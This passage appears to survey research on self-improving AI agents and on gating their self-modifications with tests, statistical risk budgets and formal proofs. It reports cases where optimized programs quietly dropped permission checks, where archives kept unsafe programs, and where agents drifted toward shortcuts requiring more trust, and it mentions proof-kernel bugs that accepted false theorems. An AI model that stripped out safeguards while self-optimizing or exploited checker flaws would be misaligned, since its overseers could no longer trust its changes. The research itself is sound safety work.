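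In a separate experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions after seeing one failed question and the correct answer. Here the feedback did direct the edits. When the model started from sound instructions, 14 of 27 revisions corrected its answer to the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score fell by 19 percentage points because the revisions also made 31% of the previously correct answers wrong. More than half of these answers failed because of their form, for example because the model ran out of space or used the wrong format.

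Only 4 of the 27 revisions raised the overall score. A gate that accepted every revision that fixed the reported failure would therefore have accepted at least ten that did not raise it. But when He had planted false rules in the instructions, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average. In a second study, where the model could not edit the rules for its answer format, revising sound instructions lowered accuracy on unseen questions by 0.2 to 1 point.

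### Better evidence for the editor

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the editing agent more than one failure to learn from. The system keeps the Huxley machine's method of choosing parents and adds two ways of making an edit. The agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line.

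In their simplified model, a task succeeds only if every capability it needs is working. Suppose a failed task needs five capabilities, one of which is broken. An editor that picks one at random has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only two of those capabilities, and the broken one is among them, picking between those two raises the chance to 1 in 2. If another agent solves the same task, whatever both agents do the same way is probably not the cause of the failure.

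The advantage depends on the two failures having the same cause. If the robot is late once because of its planner and once because of a loose wheel, looking for a common fault will mislead it. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help when the failures share a cause. In their simulation, they set the size of the advantage by hand, so the results show how much such an advantage would help but not how large it is in practice.

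On Polyglot, the system raised the score of an agent using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9% with the same scaffold. The gains are much larger than the Darwin machine's, but the underlying models differ, so we can't tell from the scores how much the comparisons contributed.

Such a gain also makes it harder to treat fixed weights as a limit on self-improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that a fixed model may guarantee an eventual ceiling, but that new tools can keep extending what the agent can do before it reaches that ceiling. They propose testing this by holding the model fixed and adding capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not run the experiment. Testing on Polyglot could not settle the question either, because an agent that already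 solves 93.3% of the tasks has little room to show improvement.

### Ranking edits before running them

Most of the money in these searches goes into testing agents that turn out to be no better. The Huxley machine's clade score cannot estimate a new edit's value, because an untested agent has no results and no descendants. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) try to predict an edit's value from the edit itself.

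In each run, the system first tests 96 edits on 16 tasks, four times each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts an agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers that summarize the text of the edit. After that, the formula stays fixed. In each of 24 rounds, the system generates eight edits, tests only the one with the highest predicted score, and keeps the four best agents so far as parents.

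Darzi and colleagues compared this method with the Huxley machine's rule for choosing parents and with a formula that uses only the parent's score. Every method had the same number of test evaluations, and the final scores come from tasks that played no part in the search. HumanEval+ is a third coding benchmark:

| Method | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
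|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 57.4% |
| Best of the 96 initial edits | 82.8% | 85.1% | 24.2% | 60.6% |
| Parent's score only | 84.2% | 85.3% | 23.0% | 60.4% |
| Huxley machine's rule | 85.1% | 86.5% | 25.7% | 64.0% |
| Parent's score and edit | 87.0% | 86.6% | 28.4% | 65.2% |

Scoring the edit gave the highest average in every column, but some of the differences were small. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, its lead over the Huxley rule was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it could be due to chance. Its lead over using the parent's score alone was 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.0.

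The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured scores (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34), so a gate that accepted edits based on them would make many mistakes. Darzi and colleagues use them only to decide what to test, so a bad prediction wastes a test but does not cause a bad agent to be installed. Testing the initial 96 edits still used about two thirds of the evaluations on Polyglot and almost three quarters on HumanEval+. The language models and the tests stayed fixed here too.

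### Failures that outlast the test that finds them

All of these systems judge an agent by tests written in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens when conditions change afterwards. They had language models repeatedly optimize small programs that were allowed to act only with permission. The models themselves stayed fixed, and separate records showed what each program actually did.

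In one task, the initial program checks for permission before every protected action. A faster version stores the result and checks again only when the permission's version number changes. It passes all the initial tests. The experimenters then introduce permissions that depend on a grant made elsewhere. Withdrawing the grant doesn't change the version number, so the faster program keeps acting without permission.

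After changes of this kind, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized became unsafe, while the initial programs remained correct. No earlier test had included such a dependency, so repeating those tests would not have revealed the problem. A higher benchmark score is evidence about the conditions the benchmark covers, and optimizing for that score favors removing precautions that those conditions never require.

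The next experiment used the Darwin machine's own code for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. After the change, 22 of 48 runs kept the same unsafe program through iteration 100, although each of their archives also contained a correct one. The unsafe program stayed at the top because the system still used its old scores. When the experimenters ranked the same archives by the current tests, all 48 selected programs passed. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, 6 of the 48 were still unsafe.

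The system has to decide both which program to edit next and which program to run. In another set of 72 histories, applying the new tests only to the programs chosen for editing left 22 unsafe programs running at the end. Applying them only to the programs chosen to run left no programs running that were unsafe by the same tests, although the system sometimes kept editing unsafe ones.

Rejecting bad candidates is not always enough either. If the incumbent and every candidate fail a new safety test, a common rule is to keep the incumbent. A gate can follow this rule and still be sound in the earlier sense, because soundness concerns only the candidates it accepts. In 14 comparisons where every program failed, keeping the incumbent never restored safety, while going back to the initial program always did.

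An old program is a safe fallback only if it passes the current tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that some programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones, so they recommend pausing if nothing in the archive passes. The robot would likewise have to retest its old planner before switching back to it. These precautions did not prevent useful optimization. In the main experiment, where the permission rules did not change, the methods using full testing and tested fallbacks each ended with correct programs that reduced running costs by more than 43%, not counting the tests.

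## How errors add up over many changes, and how a risk budget limits them

A gate that is right 99.9% of the time may be good enough for one change. But suppose the robot makes n = 1,000 changes, and each has an independent chance p = 0.001 of being fatal. The probability that all of them go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The robot therefore has about a 63% chance of making at least one fatal change. To keep this chance below 1%, it would have to reduce the risk per change to about 1 in 100,000. Testing alone can hardly establish such a low rate, since 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

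This arithmetic is the main reason to demand proof from an agent that will rewrite itself many times. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He noted that chip designers combine human ingenuity with machine-checked proof because a mistake in a finished chip is so expensive. He suggested that an AI that verified its own changes the same way might keep its goals stable through many of them.

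The 63% figure assumes that the changes fail independently. If the only danger were instead a single fault in the gate, which exists with probability 0.001 and would make every change fatal, the risk for the whole series would still be 0.1%. At the other extreme, if no two changes could fail together, the risk would be 1,000 × 0.001, or 100%. Whatever the dependence, the total risk is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of the individual risks.

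Proof helps partly because it makes failures less independent. Proofs of a thousand changes mostly rely on the same checker, chip and axioms, so much of their risk is shared and does not grow with the number of changes. With testing, each bad candidate gets a separate chance to pass by luck. Risk does accumulate across proofs when each has an assumption of its own, such as how often pallets will block a particular aisle next month.

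The chance of error can also vary from one change to the next. It rises if an accepted change weakens the gate, or if the proposer learns which errors the gate misses. If the gate becomes stricter with every change and the chance of error falls fast enough, the total risk stays small over any number of changes.

### Agents that choose slightly less than the best

Losses can also grow without bad luck. In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) restates this result and extends it to agents that are not perfectly rational.

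At every step in this model, the agent picks an action in the world and the policy that will make these two choices at the next step. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps in the future counts γᵏ times as much as one now, where γ is below 1. The agent's total discounted reward is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ = 0.99.

A perfect agent foresees what each policy would do, including any later rewrites, and evaluates the results by its present goals. Installing a worse policy would lower its expected total reward, so it never installs one. The theorem assumes that the installed policy affects the rewards and the agent's beliefs about the world only through what the policy does. Everitt and colleagues stated the result without exceptions. Tětek and colleagues found exceptions whose combined probability is zero.

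Now suppose that the agent's choices may fall short of the best by a total of ε, as measured at the first step. The expected loss from step t onwards, measured at step t, can then be as large as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The proof is short. A loss of d from step t onwards counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × d at step 1. The agent's whole shortfall at step 1 is at most ε, so d is at most ε / γᵗ⁻¹. The second term is there because nobody can lose more than everything. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit grows like this:

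| Step t | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 11 |
| 917 | about 100 |

An agent that comes close to this limit is easy to construct. It performs perfectly for 917 steps, installing the next policy in a fixed series at each step, and then earns nothing. At step 1, the total reward it will miss is worth slightly less than 0.01, so it counts as nearly optimal. The decline can come sooner if the agent discounts the future more heavily. With γ = 0.9, the limit reaches its ceiling near step 67.

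Someone who really cared so little about step 918 would have no reason to object. The problem arises when the designers care about the long run and discount only to make the calculation manageable. By the same argument, if the robot has a fixed lifetime and counts every order equally, as a Gödel machine can, then γ is 1 and the expected loss never exceeds ε. The loss also stays below ε if each successor must come within ε of the best as measured from its own first step.

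Wrong beliefs have a different effect. Suppose the robot optimizes perfectly but believes that each of two aisles carries a 1% risk of permanent breakdown per trip, when one is safe and the other carries a 2% risk. It may then always use the dangerous aisle. With γ = 0.99, it would lose about two thirds of the reward it could have earned, although each risk estimate was off by only one percentage point.

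The robot's ability to rewrite itself does not add to this heavy loss, because the robot installs only policies that are best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs remain as wrong as they were. Tětek and colleagues prove the same for an agent whose goals are slightly wrong and for one that discounts too much. If the agent also makes imperfect choices, the loss can grow.

These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical imperfect agent would decline this way, and they suggest studying random errors, which might have quite different effects. But their result shows that an agent can perform badly later even if each choice was nearly optimal when the agent made it.

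### A budget for false acceptances

When a gate relies on tests, the risk of error recurs with each candidate. Suppose a useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If the proposer submits 100 useless candidates and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead set one limit δ on the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no improvement. Each test uses up part of it:

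1. The proposer selects a candidate, using whatever earlier data it likes.
2. The gate fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the score and the way of drawing test cases. It also reserves a level αₖ for this test, the k-th, before it sees any results.
3. It runs both programs on the same newly drawn cases and records the difference in score on each one.
4. It accepts the candidate only if the result would have a probability of at most αₖ for a candidate that is no better.
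5. It counts αₖ as spent even if the candidate fails.

One possible schedule is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 0.05, the first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum of the levels never exceeds δ, however many tests there are. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. Whatever happened earlier, the k-th test accepts a candidate that is no improvement with probability at most αₖ.
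2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is called the *union bound*.
3. The probability of ever accepting such a candidate is therefore at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ.

The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, so the proposer can study all the earlier results and base each candidate on the one before. The proof does require each test to be valid given everything that came before it. If the proposer could see the test cases before choosing its candidate, the proof's first step would fail.

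With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is thus a real improvement, where δ is a small risk that the designers choose in advance. This guarantee is still much weaker than the Gödel machine's target theorem. The test compares the candidate only with the incumbent, not with what further search might have found, and the gate may never accept a change. The budget also treats a worthless change and a catastrophic one as the same kind of error.

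Candidates must not be able to alter the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of spent levels. These are part of the trusted core, and Wu and colleagues say that changing any of them needs a separate argument. If a robot could reset k to 1 after a restart, it could spend the same levels again, and the budget would no longer limit the total risk.

It can be useful to stop a test early if the candidate is clearly better. With an ordinary test, checking the result after every order would give a useless candidate many chances to pass by luck. Wu and colleagues also offer a test in the form of a bet, which can be checked any number of times. The gate starts with $1 and stakes a fixed fraction λ of its money on the candidate in each case. If the candidate's score exceeds the incumbent's by D, the money is multiplied by 1 + λD, so it shrinks when D is negative. When the candidate is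 no better, the money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/αₖ dollars is at most αₖ. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as it has that much. On the tenth test with δ = 0.05, it would need $2,200.

### How many cases a test needs

For a simpler test, with a fixed number of cases and scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of pairs that is always enough:

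n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the candidate's true gain, β is the accepted chance of missing it, and each pair is one case that both programs attempt. For the tenth test, with δ = 0.05 and a power of 80% (β = 0.2), αₖ is 0.05/110, or about 0.00045, and the two square roots are 2.77 and 1.27. The square of their sum is about 16.3. For a gain of 0.1, multiplying this by 200 gives about 3,270 pairs.

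| Test number | Pairs for a gain of 0.1 | Pairs for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,030 | 203,000 |
| 10 | 3,270 | 327,000 |
| 100 | 4,540 | 454,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,770 | 577,000 |

The risk budget requires fairly little extra testing, since the thousandth test needs less than three times as many pairs as the first. Small gains require much more, because a gain one tenth as large needs a hundred times as many pairs. If the score is the share of orders that arrive on time and the robot handles 1,000 orders a week, it can confirm a gain of ten percentage points on the tenth test with just over three weeks of orders. Confirming a gain of one point would take more than six years, but the robot has only 100,000 orders left, enough for 100 weeks.

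The formula gives a number of pairs that is enough for one simple test, but better tests may need fewer. The robot could also reuse its recorded orders, as long as it draws a new random sample for every test. The guarantee would then cover its average score on those recorded orders, not on future ones.

### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small problem where they knew the true value of every change. A program had to calculate 36 integrals by dividing each curve into between 8 and 64 pieces, and its score was the share of results within a given tolerance. A proposer suggested a different number of pieces 40 times in a row. They ran 2,000 such series with several gates. The first screened each candidate on eight cases and accepted it if it did better on average. The others used the same screening and then required a longer test:

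| Gate | Series with a false acceptance | Final score | Pairs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Further test, always at the 5% level | none observed | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Further test, with a budget of 5% in total | none observed | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The gate with the budget made no mistakes, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. The middle row shows that the improvement came from the longer test, not the budget, because a gate that allowed each candidate a 5% chance of error did just as well with slightly less work. With a stricter tolerance, screening alone also made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the others.

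A second set of experiments simulated candidates that were useful, worthless or harmful by design. The gate with the budget made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.2% of the 40-round series, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the gate with a fixed 5% level. But it rejected more of the useful changes in all four settings. In the setting with the smallest gains, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per series instead of 1.30, and its final score was about a quarter as high.

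Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. With the fixed level, at most one series in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. If accepting a change with no effect does no damage, the budget gave up real gains here to prevent nearly harmless errors. But a change that adds complexity or removes a safeguard may do harm even if it has no measurable effect.

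The strict levels were only part of the problem, because the longer test also stopped after 512 observations. It had a 28.7% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth test. With 512 observations, no test could have had more than a 14.6% chance at that stricter level. A gate with a shrinking budget therefore has to collect more evidence over time, or it will reject almost everything.

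They also used the method to train a real image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The proposer continued training the current network at three different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. It then submitted the best version. The gate drew 25,000 images at random from a pool of about 50,000 and counted those on which only one of the two networks was right:

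- On the first attempt, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the incumbent 954 times. The gate accepted the candidate, a gain of 11.9 percentage points.
- The second candidate, trained from the new incumbent, had done 0.43 points better on the proposer's own data. In the gate's test, only the candidate was right 401 times and only the incumbent 405 times, so the gate rejected it.

On a further 12,804 images, the accepted network scored 77.35%, up from 65.36% for the original, and the rejected one scored 77.39%, so the rejection sacrificed little accuracy, if any. Each test took about half a minute, whereas the training took about four hours, so careful testing can add little time. Two attempts are far too few to measure how often the gate makes mistakes, and a fixed 5% level would have led to the same two decisions.

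### Small losses that a gate allows

Wu and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study of statistical approval for repeated changes. In 2021, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied medical software whose developers keep updating its prediction model. If a regulator approves any update that is at most half a percentage point less accurate than the current version, 20 updates could all pass and leave the software ten points less accurate. Feng, Emerson and Simon call this gradual loss *bio-creep*.

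They studied approval rules that compare updates with versions approved earlier. One of their guarantees limits the probability of ever approving a bad update, much as the error budget does. But they noted that a rule with this guarantee becomes less and less likely to approve good updates as it uses up its allowance for error.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses such a budget in an agent that edits its own instructions and step limits. The schedule in Wu and colleagues' first version required the designers to name a maximum number of tests. Sengupta's schedule has no maximum, but this kind of accounting is easy to get wrong. A natural choice of levels, δ/[2k × ln²(k + 1)], adds up to 1.69 times the budget, so the 2 has to become about 3.39 to stay within it.

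Sengupta's gate is also meant to handle changes that alter the conditions of their own test. If a new planner sends the robot down aisle 7 more often, the warehouse staff may start stacking pallets elsewhere, and last week's orders become a worse guide to how the planner will perform. The gate therefore reduces the measured gain by an amount that depends on how far the change has shifted the distribution of rewards. This works only if the designers have a reliable upper limit on how strongly the surroundings react.

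The gate accepts an edit if the lower limit of its estimated gain is above a small negative number. Unless the designers set that tolerance to zero, repeated approvals could produce bio-creep. Sengupta says that published theorems support the individual statistical tools, but nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent supplies its own candidates and changes its own surroundings. The live software-repair runs left out the gate because it was too slow, so their gains (from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34 of 52 tasks, with two different models) are not evidence about the gate.

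### Why later improvements are harder to confirm

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the tasks an agent used to fail separately from the tasks it used to get right. A harness is the scaffold around a language model. Agents usually revise it in response to failures, so a change can fix those failures but break tasks the agent used to get right.

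Suppose the robot delivers 20% of its orders late, and a change gets enough of those orders delivered on time to raise the overall on-time rate by six percentage points. For the other 80%, the only available information is that the chance of being on time shifts up or down by an average of at most five points. If every shift is a loss, these orders lower the overall rate by at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so the change gains at least two points overall. The gate then subtracts an allowance for measurement error and accepts the change only if the result is still positive.

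If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β, the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the steps' guaranteed gains. As in the earlier proof, the steps do not have to be independent.

Once the agent performs well enough, the rule rejects every change. Suppose the robot now delivers 96% of its orders on time. No change can gain more than 4 points, but the rule subtracts 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points for possible losses. It would reject even a change that fixed every late order and harmed no others. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem with a second rule, which subtracts only each candidate's measured loss on the orders that used to be on time.

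Measuring improvements still takes many test runs. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs any reliable rule needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance between the agent's score and a perfect one. The table of sample sizes leads to a similar conclusion. Because the robot's score must lie between 0 and 1, a hundred improvements can average at most 0.01 each, and the simple test needs hundreds of thousands of pairs for each gain of that size.

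Cai and colleagues also checked how many good changes such a gate misses. A language model proposed 288 changes to a program that solves data-science tasks from a benchmark called DS-1000. The gate used 48 tasks for each decision and accepted two of the changes. The researchers then ran the proposed changes repeatedly on other tasks. Between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target for a useful change, depending on how the model had generated them.

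Many of those candidates may have met the target by luck, since the estimates are rough. But for one rejected candidate, the additional runs supported a gain of at least 5.5 points on the tasks they used. The gate had estimated the candidate's contribution on previously failed tasks at 14.6 points, but with so little data, the lower bound was only 3.8, below the target of 5. The agent had found an improvement, but the gate had too little evidence to accept it, and a better proposer would not have solved that problem.

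The shortage of evidence can eventually end progress altogether. Wu and colleagues show that if the levels αₖ have a finite sum and the strength of the evidence per test has a fixed limit, then the expected number of acceptances is finite, even if every candidate is an improvement. This is because the probability of acceptance is at most a constant multiple of αₖ, so the acceptance probabilities also have a finite sum. The constant can be so large that the theorem doesn't help predict when acceptances will stop. A gate can avoid the limit by using more cases in later tests, as in the table, where each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds about 1,240 pairs for a gain of 0.1.

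### When the agent can reach ever more programs

An error budget controls what the gate accepts, but the agent also has to learn from limited data which programs are worth proposing. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when self-modification destroys the conditions for learning.

They measure the flexibility, or *capacity*, of a family of prediction rules by the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. In their example, a rule answers yes or no according to whether a polynomial is positive. Polynomials of degree 9 have ten adjustable coefficients and can produce any of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers for ten different inputs. If an agent has only ten examples, some rule in this family will fit them perfectly even if the answers are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will predict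 the next case correctly.

Suppose the agent raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has. Each step looks like progress, but the capacity grows without limit. If the robot predicts failures from the sizes of its 30 past changes, and no two sizes are the same, the polynomial can match every record by degree 29, whichever changes failed.

The usual guarantee of learning is that, given enough examples, an agent will probably find a rule close to the best available one, whatever process generates the examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the families of rules it can reach, taken together. Limiting each family separately is not enough, because an agent that can move among enough families can fit any data, even if each family contains only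 one rule.

The proposed remedy requires a candidate to beat the incumbent by a set margin on separate validation data, and its family to stay below a maximum capacity that depends on how much training data the agent has. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a process that does not change, which a self-modifying robot may not be able to count on.

A fresh test like those in Statistical Gödel Machines would probably reject the robot's degree-29 rule, because the rule would do badly on new cases. The budget's guarantee holds however flexible the candidates are. But as the reachable family grows, more candidates look excellent on the old data and fail on the new, and each one uses up part of the budget.

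Formal proof alone does not solve this problem. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent makes a change only after proving that the change raises its immediate utility, yet it can still lose the ability to learn. The proofs are valid, but the utility may only measure performance on data the agent already has. To protect learning, the specification must also limit which families of programs the agent may move to.

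## Learned search with a small trusted checker

A statistical gate may need hundreds of thousands of cases to confirm a gain of one percentage point. For some changes, the proposer can instead supply a certificate that covers every case and that a short program can check. A bad proposer can then only waste time, as long as the checker and the specification are correct.

### Proof kernels and code that carries its proof

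*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces the small checkers in today's proof software, called *kernels*, to the LCF systems at Stanford and Edinburgh. In the LCF design, a theorem is a value that only a few trusted functions can create. One such function might take the theorems "A" and "if A, then B" and return the theorem "B". Search programs can call these functions in any order, but they have no other way to create a theorem.

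In Lean and Coq, two widely used proof systems, search programs instead write out a complete proof, which the kernel then checks, as Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains. Anyone can store the proof and recheck it later with a different kernel.

In 1997, George Necula applied the same division of labour to programs from untrusted sources and called it *proof-carrying code*. The receiving computer sets a safety rule, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory", and the supplier sends a proof with the program. The receiver works out from the program itself what must be true for the rule to hold, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that. This prevents a supplier from passing the check with a valid proof of something irrelevant. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is also safe.

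A *certifying algorithm* returns evidence with each answer, so a user can check the answer without proving the whole program correct. For example, a program that reports that 91 is not prime can also return the factors 7 and 13. Anyone can then confirm the answer with one multiplication, even if the program has bugs.

### A learned estimate for the route planner

Suppose the robot's exact planner uses A*, a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route from a start S to a goal G. The search keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. For each place u on the list, it adds h(u), an estimate of the remaining cost to G, to the cost of the best route found so far from S to u. It next explores the place with the lowest total, and stops when that place is G.

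A good estimate leads the search to the goal quickly, so the proposer trains a neural network to produce one. An estimate that is too high can hide the best route, however. The gate therefore accepts a table of estimates only if it meets two conditions:

- h(G) = 0.
- h(u) ≤ cost(u, v) + h(v) for every *edge*, a direct connection from u to v.

Take a map with four one-way aisles. The network's first table has h(S) = 4.5, h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 4, and its second differs only in having h(A) = 4.5:

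| Edge | Cost | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–A | 2 | 4.5 ≤ 2 + 3 | 4.5 ≤ 2 + 4.5 |
| A–G | 3 | 3 ≤ 3 + 0 | 4.5 ≤ 3 + 0 is false |
| S–B | 1 | 4.5 ≤ 1 + 4 | 4.5 ≤ 1 + 4 |
| B–G | 5 | 4 ≤ 5 + 0 | 4 ≤ 5 + 0 |

With the first table, A and B both get a total of 5. Whichever the search explores first, it returns the route through A, which costs 5. With the second table, A gets 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 and B gets 1 + 4 = 5. The search explores B, reaches G at a cost of 6, and stops because 6 is less than 6.5. It returns this route without exploring A.

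The conditions are enough because they ensure that the estimate is never too high. Adding them up along any route from u to G cancels the estimates in between and leaves h(u) ≤ the length of the route. If the search were about to return a route of length 6 when the best one had length 5, some unexplored place on the best route would have a total of at most 5, and the search would have explored that place first.

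Checking a map with 10,000 edges takes 10,000 additions and comparisons for each goal, regardless of the size of the network. The check remains valid if a pallet blocks an aisle, because the conditions for the other edges still hold, but it can fail if someone opens a shortcut.

This gate is sound for route cost, but not complete. If h(A) were 3.4, the table would fail on A–G, although the search would still find the best route. The check also doesn't show that the network is useful, since a table of zeros passes but gives the search no guidance. The robot has to test search speed separately, but a mistake in that test can only waste time.

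The same inequalities can certify that a finished route is optimal. Raising h(S) to 5 in the first table breaks none of them, so no route from S costs less than 5. The route through A costs exactly 5, so it is optimal whichever program found it.

### What learned provers can now prove

The proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years. Language models can now write many proofs about software, and they have improved quickly. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the proof hints removed from programs written in Dafny. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models. In February, *AlgoVeri* (2026) still described Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, as significant barriers for language models. By May, GPT-5.4 had solved 95.0%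 of 423 Lean specifications in Yao's tests, with up to 50 calls for each.

The most detailed cost figures concern VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competition problems, each with a reviewed specification and a Rust program. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the programs correct on the first attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restated the whole benchmark as 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them for $1,792, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per theorem. A second run tried a cheaper model first and used Opus only where that model failed, which reduced the recorded total to $643.

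These success rates are not directly comparable, because the newer agents could revise each proof up to 40 times after seeing the checker's error messages. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so feedback from the checker made a large difference. The model may have seen the benchmark's own Verus proofs, which were public. Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the tool. They don't yet know how well the results carry over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specification first.

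Results on real software range from about half of the theorems to all of them. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. With up to 30 attempts per lemma, the model proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules and 217 more about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in other, mostly easier collections. But people had already proved the Iris lemmas, and the model may have seen some of those proofs in training.

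A much smaller model proved 51.67% of the seL4 theorems in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51.0% success rate on proofs from whole Rust projects, and its system also verified 23 previously unverified functions in one project. Provers depend heavily on finding the right earlier lemmas. In *SeVerus* (2026), which uses six real Rust projects, withholding such context made all three models prove less and cost more.

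In the earlier comparison between testing a planner and proving it good, proof was worthwhile only if a bad planner would lose more than 370 units. That threshold would fall to 29 units if a proof attempt took ten minutes instead of five hours and succeeded for 90% of the good planners instead of half. The 90% is optimistic for now, because the benchmarks consist of precise statements that people already knew to be provable.

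### Agents that rewrite how they search for proofs

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes an agent that modifies its own method of proving theorems. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and working procedure, including the part that produces the next modification. It cannot change the language model's weights, Lean, or the program that manages the benchmark and calculates the scores. This program ignores the agent's claims of success and runs Lean on the original theorem combined with the agent's proof.

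The first agent made one attempt at each proof and could not repair it. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system kept an archive and favoured high-scoring parents with few children. After each generation, it could replace up to six problems that every agent had solved, sometimes with harder ones.

After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 separate competition problems, up from 12.7% for the first agent. In a second run, where the benchmark never changed, the best tested agent reached 32.0%. Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the first run and only two from the second, which favours the changing benchmark. They also ran each version only once. A hand-designed system using a different language model had reached 99.2% on the same test.

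Most of the successful changes were simple. The agents learned to use Lean's error messages to repair their proofs a limited number of times, and to check that a lemma existed before using it. They also tried to break theorems into smaller lemmas, but they often failed to combine the lemmas into a complete proof, and partial proofs earned no credit.

Lean guarantees here that a solved problem is really solved, but not that a new agent is better than the old one. The best agent of the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the separate problems, slightly fewer than the initial agent. The system still accepted self-modifications based on a benchmark score, although this score was much harder to fake than the one in the Darwin machine's experiment with removable markers.

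The successful agents also kept using *native_decide*, a Lean command that settles a question by running compiled code. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this requires trusting the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Serbanuta and colleagues forbid the command. Li and colleagues report no false proofs, but their agents evolved towards a shortcut that requires trusting more code.

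### When the checker is wrong

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two within a week, and each had allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted as a theorem. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs blocked that exploit but, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), not the second.

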